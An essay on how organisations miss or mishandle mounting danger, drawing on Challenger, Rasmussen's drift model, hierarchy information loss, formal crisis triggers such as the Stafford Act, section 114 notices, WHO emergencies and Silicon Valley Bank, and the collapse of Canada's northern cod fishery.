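Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for hot gas to erode them. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers found erosion after 14 of the 24 missions before the Challenger accident. Each time, they studied the damage and concluded that it was tolerable, and flights continued. They then judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan says they "continually expanded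 the bounds of acceptable risk".

Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. Her paper *System Effects* explains how the pattern of damage misled the engineers. A flight with erosion was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. Unusually bad damage seemed to result from circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Later, erosion became so common that the engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

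The successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if each launch had carried a 12 per cent chance of disaster, NASA would have had about a one in 20 chance of 24 successes in a row.

The forecast for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 was about −1°C, and no shuttle had flown with its booster joints colder than 12°C. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting. Their evidence looked mixed, because gas had leaked past the joint seals on the coldest previous launch but also on one at 24°C. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

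The engineers had concentrated on flights with damage. A presidential commission later included the undamaged flights and counted only the type of joint that had failed. All four launches below 18°C had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged launches would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. This evidence was available before the launch, but the commission knew which type of joint to count and which variable to check, whereas the engineers had many to choose from.

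Vaughan blames what she calls structural secrecy. Each of NASA's four levels of launch review relied on the analysis of the engineers closest to the erosion problem, so reviewers at the upper levels approved a judgement they could not check. The internal safety office depended on NASA for its budget and could not run its own tests. Vaughan rejects the idea that middle managers hid the erosion, because everyone at NASA knew about it. She also notes that NASA did stop flights for problems it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct.

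In 2003 a piece of insulating foam punctured the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up as it returned to Earth. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem only months before the accident. The investigators found strong parallels with Challenger, which supports Vaughan's account. But she worked on the investigation, and its staff compared the new evidence with her earlier findings from the start, which may have made similarities easier to see.

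Researchers have since applied her idea to hospitals, refineries and nuclear plants. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 such works and found them mostly conceptual. They cite one study in which reports of anomalies fell over time before each shuttle accident. The study suggests that engineers had stopped regarding some anomalies as worth reporting, but reports would also have fallen if the engineers had fixed the early faults.

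### Drift towards the boundary

The normalisation of deviance explains how standards can move, but not why they would move towards danger. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, attributes this direction to the pressures of ordinary work. An organisation has to avoid going bankrupt, overworking its staff and causing an accident. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both tend to move work towards the boundary of safe operation.

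A company's accounts show when it is losing money, and its staff know when they are exhausted, but there may be no sign that it is close to an accident. Rasmussen points out that when a plant has several safeguards, the failure of one has no immediate visible effect.

Suppose a plant has four independent safeguards against an explosion. The plant needs them ten times a year, and each fails one time in ten, so all four will fail together about once in 1,000 years. If one safeguard stops working because staff no longer maintain it, the plant can expect an explosion about once a century. If two stop working, it can expect one about once a decade. Even then, most years will pass without an explosion, so cutting maintenance will seem safe. The remaining safeguards mask the loss, as the autopilot did on China Airlines Flight 006. To detect the loss, the plant has to test each safeguard separately.

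Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew working patterns. People in different departments made these decisions, each trying to save time or money in their own area. None of them could easily see how their decisions reduced overall safety.

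Rasmussen sees the same migration towards the boundary of safe operation in court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. But companies that never have a disaster face the same pressures, and he did not compare the two groups. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the migration in a computer simulation, which shows that his account is coherent but not how often real organisations migrate this way.

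Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins are enough, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while they counter the pressure of everyday work. He recommends making the boundary of safe operation visible and letting staff practise working near it.

### What a hierarchy loses

Some warnings reach a person who understands them but not the person who can act on them. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. He argued that control falls as an organisation adds levels, even if everyone is honest and shares the same aims.

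Information is lost at each level of an organisation, and the losses compound. If each level passes on 90 per cent of what matters, a report that goes through five levels arrives with 59 per cent of it (0.9⁵). If the director's orders lose as much on the way down, the shop floor gets correct instructions on only about 35 per cent of what mattered.

Williamson relied partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. After 18 people had copied a drawing of an owl in turn, it had become recognisably a cat. Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

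Removing levels of management helps only if the remaining managers can still listen properly to their subordinates. A company of 10,000 workers has four links between the shop floor and the top if each manager has ten subordinates, and six if each has five. If 90 per cent of the information survives each of the four links, 66 per cent reaches the top. If managers with only five subordinates listen better, so that 95 per cent survives each link, 74 per cent reaches the top despite the two extra links.

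The calculation assumes a single route and no way to recover what is lost. A director who receives the same report by two independent routes that each deliver 59 per cent of it will get about 83 per cent. Inspectors and staff councils can provide a second route.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) argue in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its managers know too little to diagnose what is wrong. In their simulation, which extends Williamson's idea over time, a manager with poor information asks poor questions, the answers leave her less informed, and her next questions are worse. Control collapsed permanently within 100 periods in eight of ten runs, and the other two collapsed when the simulation ran for longer.

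In the published code, a manager starts with information of quality x = 1, which is perfect. After each exchange with her subordinate, the new quality is

(1 − g) × x^1.2 + 0.003,

with a maximum of 1. Here g is the random loss in communication. It is usually zero, but about one time in six it lies somewhere between zero and 2 per cent. The 0.003 is extra information that the subordinate volunteers.

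When x is above about 0.985, the information the subordinate volunteers outweighs the effect of the exponent 1.2, and quality tends to recover. Below that level the exponent has the larger effect, and quality eventually falls to less than 1 per cent. Control engineers would call 0.985 the edge of the recoverable set, and one bad exchange can push the manager below it.

The result therefore depends on the exponent. In an earlier version without it, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn found no collapse. They considered that version unrealistic because experiments show more distortion when a message makes less sense to the recipient. However, they chose the value of 1.2 themselves.

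The collapse also depends on how little the subordinate volunteers. If he restored 0.02 of the information each time instead of 0.003, he would make up for even the largest possible loss, and the organisation would never collapse. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, who write that their model "does not prove anything", argue that better procedures can only postpone failure, because human communication is never perfect. In their model, however, imperfect communication does no harm if the subordinate restores information as fast as it is lost. Losses larger than the model's code allows could still cause a collapse, but a real company could then bring in outside auditors, whom the model leaves out.

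They also describe a United Nations soil survey that one of them came across in Sierra Leone in the 1980s. Its foreign experts had no transport and could do no useful work, yet they were still there two or three years later. He suspects that the project's plans and budget were in perfect order, so an official who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

### Crises with no clear beginning

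Some problems grow so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to raise the alarm. In 2020 the political scientists Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard called these problems creeping crises, which they describe as threats that develop over a long time and across borders and show early signs in smaller events. Public attention to them rises and falls, and the authorities never deal with them fully. Antibiotic resistance is one example.

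Suppose 5 per cent of infections at a hospital resist the usual drug, and the share grows by a twentieth each year. The next year it is 5.25 per cent, a change few doctors would notice. After 30 years it is about 22 per cent, although no year was much worse than the one before. A hospital that compares each year only with the last makes the mistake NASA made with its O-rings. It could compare each year with the original 5 per cent instead, but someone would have to choose that baseline and keep it when staff and priorities changed.

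The concept is harder to use for prediction. Many slow problems level off or disappear, and an official cannot tell from the early signs alone which ones will become crises. If she treats them all as emergencies, she will soon run out of money and public patience.

### High reliability and normal accidents

Some organisations do dangerous work every day, apparently without frequent disasters, which suggests that these pressures can be resisted. In the 1980s Todd La Porte and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study some of these organisations, including American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They found that during busy periods authority shifted to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. On the carriers, even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

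Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew lessons from such organisations for other managers. They argued that the best of these organisations treat small failures as signs of larger trouble and resist simple explanations. In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commander diverted the aircraft already in flight to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool, and praised the sailor at a ceremony the next day. Both the report and the praise work against the normalisation of deviance.

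In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

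Adding a safeguard can make such a system harder to understand. However, in passages quoted in *Barry Turner*, Perrow attributes most accidents in risky systems to major failures that people could have prevented, and only "a substantial minority" to unexpected interactions.

Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

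Sagan thought that such cases supported Perrow, because a safety device had nearly caused a catastrophe. A supporter of La Porte could reply that people noticed the error in time, as they would in a reliable organisation. La Porte also denied claiming that good organisation could prevent every accident. A near miss cannot settle the dispute if both sides can explain it.

Both sides also chose their cases by outcome. La Porte's group looked for organisations with good records, which can result from luck. An organisation that has gone twenty years without a major accident could still have a true accident rate as high as one every seven years, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Perrow worked mainly from accidents, and he later criticised accident investigations because they examine "only systems that failed". The two kinds of organisation may also differ in other ways. An aircraft carrier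 has a large crew and a generous budget, while NASA was trying to fly more missions than it could afford.

### Hindsight and inevitable failure

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to think the ending it was given had been the likely one, even when he asked people to judge as if they did not know it.

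Wohlstetter had warned of this effect. In a passage quoted by History News Network, she writes that it is far easier after the event to tell which signals mattered. Turner also cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

Documents from before a disaster offer some protection against hindsight. The letter about the Pantglas schools shows that somebody saw a danger in 1963. But to judge whether ignoring the letter was reasonable, an investigator would also need to know what share of similar letters to officials were about tips that never moved.

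Some failures may have been unforeseeable even with a careful reading of the evidence. In 1988, part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines jet in flight. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the case to argue that an accident can happen without anyone making an error, because engineers sometimes rely on well-supported beliefs that turn out to be false.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and reforms that reduce one kind of error tend to increase another. Israel mobilised its forces in May 1973 after signs that Egypt might attack, but no attack came. The false alarm was expensive, and it made Israeli leaders more reluctant to mobilise in October, when Egypt did attack.

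Betts argues convincingly that failures will continue, but does not show that their rate is fixed. A government can investigate complaints from outsiders, pay for independent tests and give junior staff a safe way to report mistakes. It can also prepare defences that work without warning, or set a formal trigger so that the response does not depend on anyone's judgement during a crisis.

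## How do institutions formally declare that a problem is beyond them?

Some laws set out when an authority should officially declare that it cannot cope, who must make the declaration, and what happens next. Legislators have written such laws for storms, council debts, epidemics and failing banks, with very uneven results.

### Disaster requests under the Stafford Act

When a storm hits an American town, the local government responds first and the state helps if needed. If the state cannot cope either, its governor can ask the president to declare a major disaster under the Stafford Act of 1988. The Act, as quoted in Texas Appleseed's *FEMA Review Council Report*, requires the governor to find that an effective response is "beyond the capabilities of the State and the affected local governments". A declaration gives access to several federal programmes, including Public Assistance, which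 normally pays at least 75 per cent of the cost of clearing debris and repairing roads and public buildings.

Before requesting a federal disaster declaration, a state usually asks the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to help assess the damage. FEMA then makes a recommendation, and the president decides. For Public Assistance, FEMA compares the damage with the state's population. Rumbach's *A New Politics of Federal Disaster Declarations?* puts the usual 2026 threshold at $1.94 per resident, so a state of 10 million people would typically need about $19.4 million of damage.

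The Act's test concerns a state's capability, but the indicator measures damage. Two states of the same size have the same threshold even if one has a large disaster fund and an experienced emergency service and the other has neither. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that states' response capabilities do vary widely.

A statewide average can also hide severe local damage. If a flood destroys $5 million of roads in a county of 5,000 people, the loss is $1,000 per county resident, but in a state of 10 million it is only 50 cents per state resident. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), a 2018 law required FEMA to give more weight to severe local damage and to other recent disasters.

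Other critics think the threshold is too low. FEMA set it at $1 in 1986 and did not begin adjusting it for inflation until 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Will Disaster-Stricken Communities Receive FEMA Aid?* describes a later proposal to adjust the threshold for past inflation and each state's taxable resources, which would have raised it by 2 to 149 per cent. FEMA calculated that this would have reduced declarations with Public Assistance between 2008 and 2017 by 27 per cent. In April 2025 the agency's acting head drafted a memo proposing to raise the threshold by 400 per cent.

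The system's strength is its speed. A governor can request an expedited declaration before officials finish assessing the damage, and GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* notes that federal help is also available when officials only expect a disaster to exceed local capabilities. Governors have little reason to wait, since voters rarely blame them for a hurricane and the help is valuable.

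For the same reason, a governor may ask for help that the state doesn't need, so somebody has to check the requests. The president does this and has wide discretion. In a May letter, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that President Trump was reportedly the first president to deny Public Assistance for a major disaster with damage above the threshold. They are his political opponents, and the denial was within his powers because the threshold only guides FEMA's advice. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* would require the president to give governors detailed reasons for each approval or denial.

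### Section 114 notices

An English council must balance its budget each year and normally cannot borrow to pay for day-to-day services. Under section 114 of the Local Government Finance Act 1988, its chief finance officer must issue a report, known as a section 114 notice, if the year's spending is likely to exceed the money available. Local Government Lawyer's *One in ten municipal authorities facing section 114 notices* explains that the notice stops all new spending except on services the law requires. Councillors then have 21 days to meet and decide what to do. Newspapers call this bankruptcy, although a council cannot legally go bankrupt and must keep running services such as social care.

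The officer has a personal duty to issue the notice, so the councillors who would be blamed cannot veto it. But she still works for them, and she has to judge what "likely" means.

A parliamentary committee counted eight councils that issued a notice in the six years to February 2024, compared with none in the previous 18, according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs raise alarm on council finances*. One of the eight was Birmingham, among the largest councils in Europe, which later sought permission for a larger tax rise to help close a £300 million gap.

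Woking, a much smaller council in Surrey, was another. In June 2023 its notice forecast a deficit of £1.2 billion against core funding of £16 million. The council had borrowed heavily for years to invest in property. The test in section 114 was not met as long as the council could cover each year's costs, and by the time its finance officer issued the notice, the debt was far too large to repay by cutting services.

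A notice does not automatically bring a council any money. The Institute for Government lists the usual remedies as selling assets, borrowing and raising council tax. It points out that a council can sell a building only once, that it must repay loans with interest, and that neither step reduces demand for services. In 2023, after Croydon had issued three notices in just over two years, the government let it raise council tax by 15 per cent, three times the normal limit.

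The number of section 114 notices is a poor guide to how many councils are in trouble, because a council can ask the government for "exceptional financial support" instead. This is usually permission to pay everyday costs with borrowed money or the proceeds of asset sales. The MJ, a local government magazine, reported in February 2026 that Brighton and Hove had requested £15 million in support. In a 2024 survey covered in Local Government Lawyer's *Half of councils could issue section 114 notice in next five years*, 51 per cent of councils thought they were likely to issue a notice within five years, and 14 expected to do so within the next financial year.

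The government hopes to reduce the need for both by changing how it shares out money. The minister Alison McGovern said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Local Government Finance* (2026), that nine in ten councils would now receive funding that broadly matched their assessed needs, up from about a third. But The MJ reported in June 2026 that Westmorland and Furness might have to issue a notice unless it found £40 million of savings.

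### International health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an emergency on behalf of countries that have not asked it to. Under the International Health Regulations, its Director-General takes advice from an expert committee and decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The outbreak must be extraordinary, threaten to spread to other countries and potentially need a coordinated response. The Director-General then issues recommendations on matters such as travel and screening, but governments do not have to follow them.

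Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014. By late June, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. More than 11,000 had died by the end of the epidemic.

WHO had plenty of evidence before August. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, officials worried in June that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act. An independent panel commissioned by WHO and led by Barbara Stocking found the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable. It also suggested an intermediate level of alert, so that the Director-General would not have to choose between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing.

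An earlier declaration might not have been enough, because it would not have supplied doctors or beds. WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments took strong measures only after the Director-General called it a pandemic on 11 March, even though that word had no legal meaning in the regulations at the time. Member states later added a "pandemic emergency" as a higher level of alarm, according to Think Global Health.

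The World Health Organization's new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", took effect on 19 September 2025 under amendments to the International Health Regulations. According to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), the conditions for declaring one include a threat of spread across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems. The second condition explicitly concerns whether governments can cope. The amendments became binding on every member state that did not object in time. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, reports that the United States and a few other countries rejected them, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty.

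The new level would not have prevented WHO's delay over Ebola in 2014, because it sits above the existing emergency level, which WHO was slow to declare. The member states did not add the intermediate alert that Stocking's panel had suggested.

### Prompt corrective action

In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover, and their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action, which takes much of the decision to close a bank away from regulators.

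The rule sorts banks into five categories by capital, roughly the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. To be in the top category, a bank must meet several tests, including having core capital of at least 6.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Below 4.5 per cent, it is "undercapitalised" and must limit its growth and submit a plan to raise more capital. If its capital falls further, regulators can force it to dismiss directors. Once its tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of total assets, regulators normally have 90 days to appoint a receiver.

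This rule gives supervisors much less freedom to let a friendly bank carry on for another year. But it helps only if capital falls before the bank is beyond rescue. Regulators considered adding triggers based on other signs of trouble, as GAO recommended in 2011, but did not adopt them. Congress had also told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to write rules for earlier intervention in large banks, using measures such as liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it). According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the Federal Reserve proposed such rules in 2012 but never finalised them.

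### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Between 2019 and 2021 its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Such bonds are safe if the bank holds them until they mature, but they lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5 per cent a year is worth about $76 once new bonds pay 4.5 per cent. Government insurance did not cover more than 94 per cent of the bank's deposits, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of danger.

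Seven weeks after the bank failed, the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review by staff who had not been directly involved in the supervision. In *Key Takeaways*, they concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had acted too slowly on the problems they did find. The dates below come from that part of the review and from the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

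| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Weak management of interest-rate risk | Issued no formal finding on it |
| November 2021 | Unsuitable stress tests and unrealistic plans for emergency funding | Issued six findings, but put off a possible downgrade for poor governance |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three findings that required immediate attention |
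| August 2022 | The same weaknesses in governance | Downgraded the bank's management and overall ratings |
| August to September 2022 | Cash shortfalls of about $18 billion over 30 days and $23 billion over 90 days in the bank's own stress tests | Kept the liquidity rating at "satisfactory" |
| November 2022 | Unreliable simulations of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and planned a downgrade for early 2023 |

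The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, not counting four on consumer protection. An agreement that would have committed it to fixing some of the problems was still in draft.

Supervisors hesitated partly because earlier supervisors had rated the bank well. In late 2021 a new team considered a downgrade, but officials decided they needed more evidence to overturn a "satisfactory" rating that was only a few months old. Federal Reserve staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. The bank's strong profits also reassured supervisors, much as successful flights had reassured NASA's engineers.

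The examiners also failed to recognise how serious the shortfalls were. In August 2022 they wrote to the bank that its liquidity showed "a sufficient buffer". The economist Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that their recommendations were almost all about models and procedures, while the losses on the bank's bonds were in its public quarterly reports. The Fed OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reached a similar view. A surveillance team in Washington had put the bank's parent company on a watch list in June 2022, but the examiners never carried out a full review of its interest-rate risk, though they had scheduled one for May 2023.

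Meanwhile, the bank changed how it measured its risks without making itself any safer. When its models showed too much interest-rate risk in April 2022, it assumed that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. In October it revised two assumptions in its stress test, which reduced the cash it appeared to need by about $8 billion and $5 billion.

Prompt corrective action never applied to Silicon Valley Bank, because its core capital ratio was about 15 per cent at the end of 2022, more than twice the 6.5 per cent line. Accounting rules let a bank value a bond at roughly what it paid if it intends to hold the bond until it matures, and the bank had classified most of its bonds this way. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the unrecorded losses on these bonds at more than $15 billion, compared with tangible common equity of $11.8 billion. The Congressional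 Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* notes that the bank's capital did not look low compared with its peers'.

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion. Requests for another $100 billion followed on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank, which had been in the top capital category two days earlier. Later estimates put the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $16 billion.

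A trigger based on the bond losses would have given supervisors months instead of days to act. But rising rates left most American banks with some such losses in 2022, so a sensitive trigger would also have forced action against many banks that survived. Federal Reserve officials also told GAO that more specific criteria would limit examiners' discretion when new kinds of risk appear. That discretion had not helped in this case, though GAO's evidence does not show how often it helps elsewhere.

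The review is open to dispute. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the work was done quickly and with the benefit of hindsight. The review puts part of the blame on looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018. Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision at the central bank, has long objected to this account and has started an outside review, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July 2026, the inspector general was asked whether the new review was a waste of public money.

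### Courts that rule on their own authority

A court may understand a dispute and be able to enforce its judgment, but have no legal authority to hear the case. American federal judges must dismiss a case as soon as they find that they lack jurisdiction, even if both sides want them to continue.

A court usually decides for itself whether it has jurisdiction, a power lawyers call competence-competence. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, for example, gives that court the power to settle any dispute about its own jurisdiction. Letting a court rule on its own authority looks circular, but it prevents defendants from blocking cases simply by denying that authority. If a second court were asked to settle the matter, a defendant could deny its authority too.

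A body that overestimates its authority may also misjudge challenges to that authority. Arbitrators, the private judges whom companies often choose to settle disputes, have a financial reason to overestimate their authority, since they may earn more if the case goes ahead. Many countries therefore let an ordinary court check an arbitrator's ruling on jurisdiction.

One such check arose from a contract to house Pakistani pilgrims in Mecca, which the Saudi company Dallah had signed with a trust created by Pakistan's government. The trust later ceased to exist. Arbitrators in Paris ruled that the contract bound the government itself, which gave them jurisdiction over it, and ordered the government to pay about $20 million. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court examined the question of jurisdiction afresh under French law and refused to enforce the award, because it found that the government had never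 agreed to arbitration. About three months later the Paris Court of Appeal applied the same law and upheld the arbitrators' decision.

An appeal moves the question from the arbitrators to judges with no stake in the answer, but those judges can still disagree. Appeals also have to end somewhere, as does a chain of monitors checking other monitors. The International Court of Justice has no court above it, so when it ruled in 1984 that it had jurisdiction over Nicaragua's case against the United States, the American government could not appeal, and the government withdrew from the case.

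### Why some triggers fire late

Courts can often decide whether they have jurisdiction before hearing evidence on the rest of the case. A declaration that a problem exceeds an institution's capacity may come much later, depending on which measure lawmakers choose as the trigger. A bank's capital or a council's spending in a single year can look healthy while losses or debts build up elsewhere. FEMA's damage figure is also a late measure, since it counts what a storm has already destroyed, but the delay matters less because a hurricane is obvious without an indicator.

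An institution can also avoid a trigger more easily if it calculates the variable that sets it off. Silicon Valley Bank could change its stress tests, and AI companies are in a similar position when they test their models against their own safety thresholds.

An official deciding whether to declare a problem beyond her also has to weigh the harm to herself. Suppose she thinks the problem is beyond her with probability p. Declaring it does her harm c, in blame or lost authority, and if the problem is beyond her, the help that follows brings her a benefit h. She expects to gain by declaring once p is greater than c/h. If c is 10 and h is 100, she should declare when the probability passes 10 per cent. If h is only 12, she will wait until she is about 83 per cent sure.

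A governor who asks for disaster aid has little to lose and much help to gain, so he asks early and perhaps too often. A council's finance officer has less reason to issue a notice, because it will embarrass her employers and bring little except permission to borrow and tax. In 2014 the countries with Ebola stood to lose trade and travel after a declaration that promised them no money, and WHO officials took their likely anger into account. None of these calculations includes the harm to people who have no say in the decision, such as patients in the next country to be infected.

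An automatic trigger avoids the calculation, because nobody has to volunteer. Discretion then lies with the people who choose the variable and set the threshold, and with the supervisors who must decide what to do about signs the trigger leaves out. Another approach is to make it easier to ask for help. English councils, for example, can apply for exceptional financial support without issuing a notice and freezing their spending. But a council that sells a building to pay this year's wages will need another source of money next year, and its finance officer may have no reason to issue a notice until there are no buildings left to sell.

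## What happens when a governing system misjudges what it can govern?

In 1982 a Canadian government task force forecast that the country's quota for northern cod, the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Ten years after the forecast, the government closed the fishery because so few cod were left. Canada's fisheries ministry had overestimated its control, like the fire crew that stays to fight a hopeless fire. In the 1970s several political scientists had warned that whole democracies were becoming ungovernable, which looks more like a false alarm.

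### The collapse of the northern cod

Boats caught an average of about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year in the century before 1950, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament. Foreign trawlers then pushed the catch to a peak of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, but by 1978 it had fallen below 140,000. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles and set out to rebuild the stock. From 1984 the ministry aimed to let boats take about 16 per cent of the catchable fish each year, so its quotas depended on an estimate of how many there were.

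Baird, Bishop and Murphy, the government scientists who made the estimates, later explained what had gone wrong in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*. They had two sources of evidence, trawls by research ships and the catch rates of commercial trawlers. The research trawls always indicated a smaller stock than the commercial catch rates did. The scientists usually chose a figure midway between the two, although they had no justification for weighting them equally.

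Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet got better at finding and catching cod. Trawlers also fished where cod gathered to spawn. If a stock halves but the remaining fish crowd into equally dense shoals, a trawler's catch rate hardly changes, much as the thermometer in the leaking greenhouse kept reading 20°C.

In 1986 the research ships caught far more cod than the year before. The stock could not have grown that fast, but the scientists had reasons to think the 1984 and 1985 figures were too low, because the water had been unusually cold and catches of lightly fished flatfish had dropped too. So they gave the 1986 figure a lot of weight, and in 1987 they put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. Later analysis showed that they had been right about 1984 and 1985, but that the 1986 figure was much too high. The revised estimate for 1986 was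 about 60 per cent of the original, or roughly 900,000 tonnes, which made the usual quota of 266,000 tonnes 30 per cent of the stock rather than 18 per cent.

Fishermen who used traps and nets near the shore had doubted the official view for years. The catches Emery reports, in thousands of tonnes, show why.

| Year | Quota | Inshore catch | Offshore catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 230 | 113 | 117 |
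| 1984 | 266 | 98 | 135 |
| 1986 | 266 | 72 | 179 |
| 1988 | 266 | 101 | 168 |
| 1989 | 235 | 103 | 151 |
| 1990 | 199 | 113 | 106 |
| 1991 | 190 | 60 | 90 |

Between 1982 and 1986 the inshore catch fell by more than a third while the offshore catch rose by half. Inshore fishermen reported that their catch rates fell by 40 per cent in traps and 75 per cent in gillnets between 1980 and 1991, according to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*.

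An independent panel under Leslie Harris examined the estimates in 1989. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, found that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals". The panel thought the scientists might have taken the fishermen's scepticism as a warning if they had been less committed to the idea that the strategy was working. But the inshore evidence was ambiguous, because catches near the shore had failed before, sometimes for several years, when changes in the sea altered the cod's migration, and by 1988 the inshore catch had largely recovered.

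The scientists recognised their error in the autumn of 1988, and in January 1989 they advised that a quota of 125,000 tonnes would meet the ministry's target. The minister set it at 235,000, which he said would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". In March 1990 his successor accepted most of the Harris panel's recommendations but refused its call for a further cut that year. By official figures, boats took about 620,000 tonnes from 1989 to 1991, compared with the 375,000 that three years at 125,000 tonnes would have allowed.

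Even the Harris panel underestimated the danger. It found that fishing had killed cod at more than twice the planned rate since 1977, yet it saw no "immediate threat" to the stock's survival. By 1992 the estimated weight of spawning fish was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million in the early 1960s.

On 2 July 1992 the government announced a two-year moratorium and emergency payments for about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers. It did not formally end the moratorium until 2024.

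Scientists still disagree about the causes. Rose (2000) describes polarised arguments over whether fishing or a changing environment did more of the damage. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, tested the theory that too few young cod had survived to replace the old ones. They detected no shortage of young fish in six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993, although they would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20 per cent. The usual lesson about commercial catch rates is also disputed. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* points out that researchers have not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data.

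The ministry lacked knowledge more than authority. Its authority had some gaps, since European boats fished the edge of the stock outside the 200-mile limit, and the province licensed fish plants that needed cod to stay open. But usually only 3 to 5 per cent of the stock was outside the limit, and the ministry could stop Canadian boats whenever it chose. It did not know the size of the stock well enough to take a sixth of it safely every year. A cruder method, closing large areas of sea to fishing, might have worked better, because it limits the share of the stock that boats can reach even if nobody knows how big the stock is.

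### Seeing like a state

The political scientist James C. Scott explained such errors in general terms in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). To tax or manage a population, officials need it to be "legible", so they replace local variety with standard records such as surnames, land registers and maps. These records leave out whatever the officials have no use for. The errors arise when officials treat the records as complete and reshape the world to match them.

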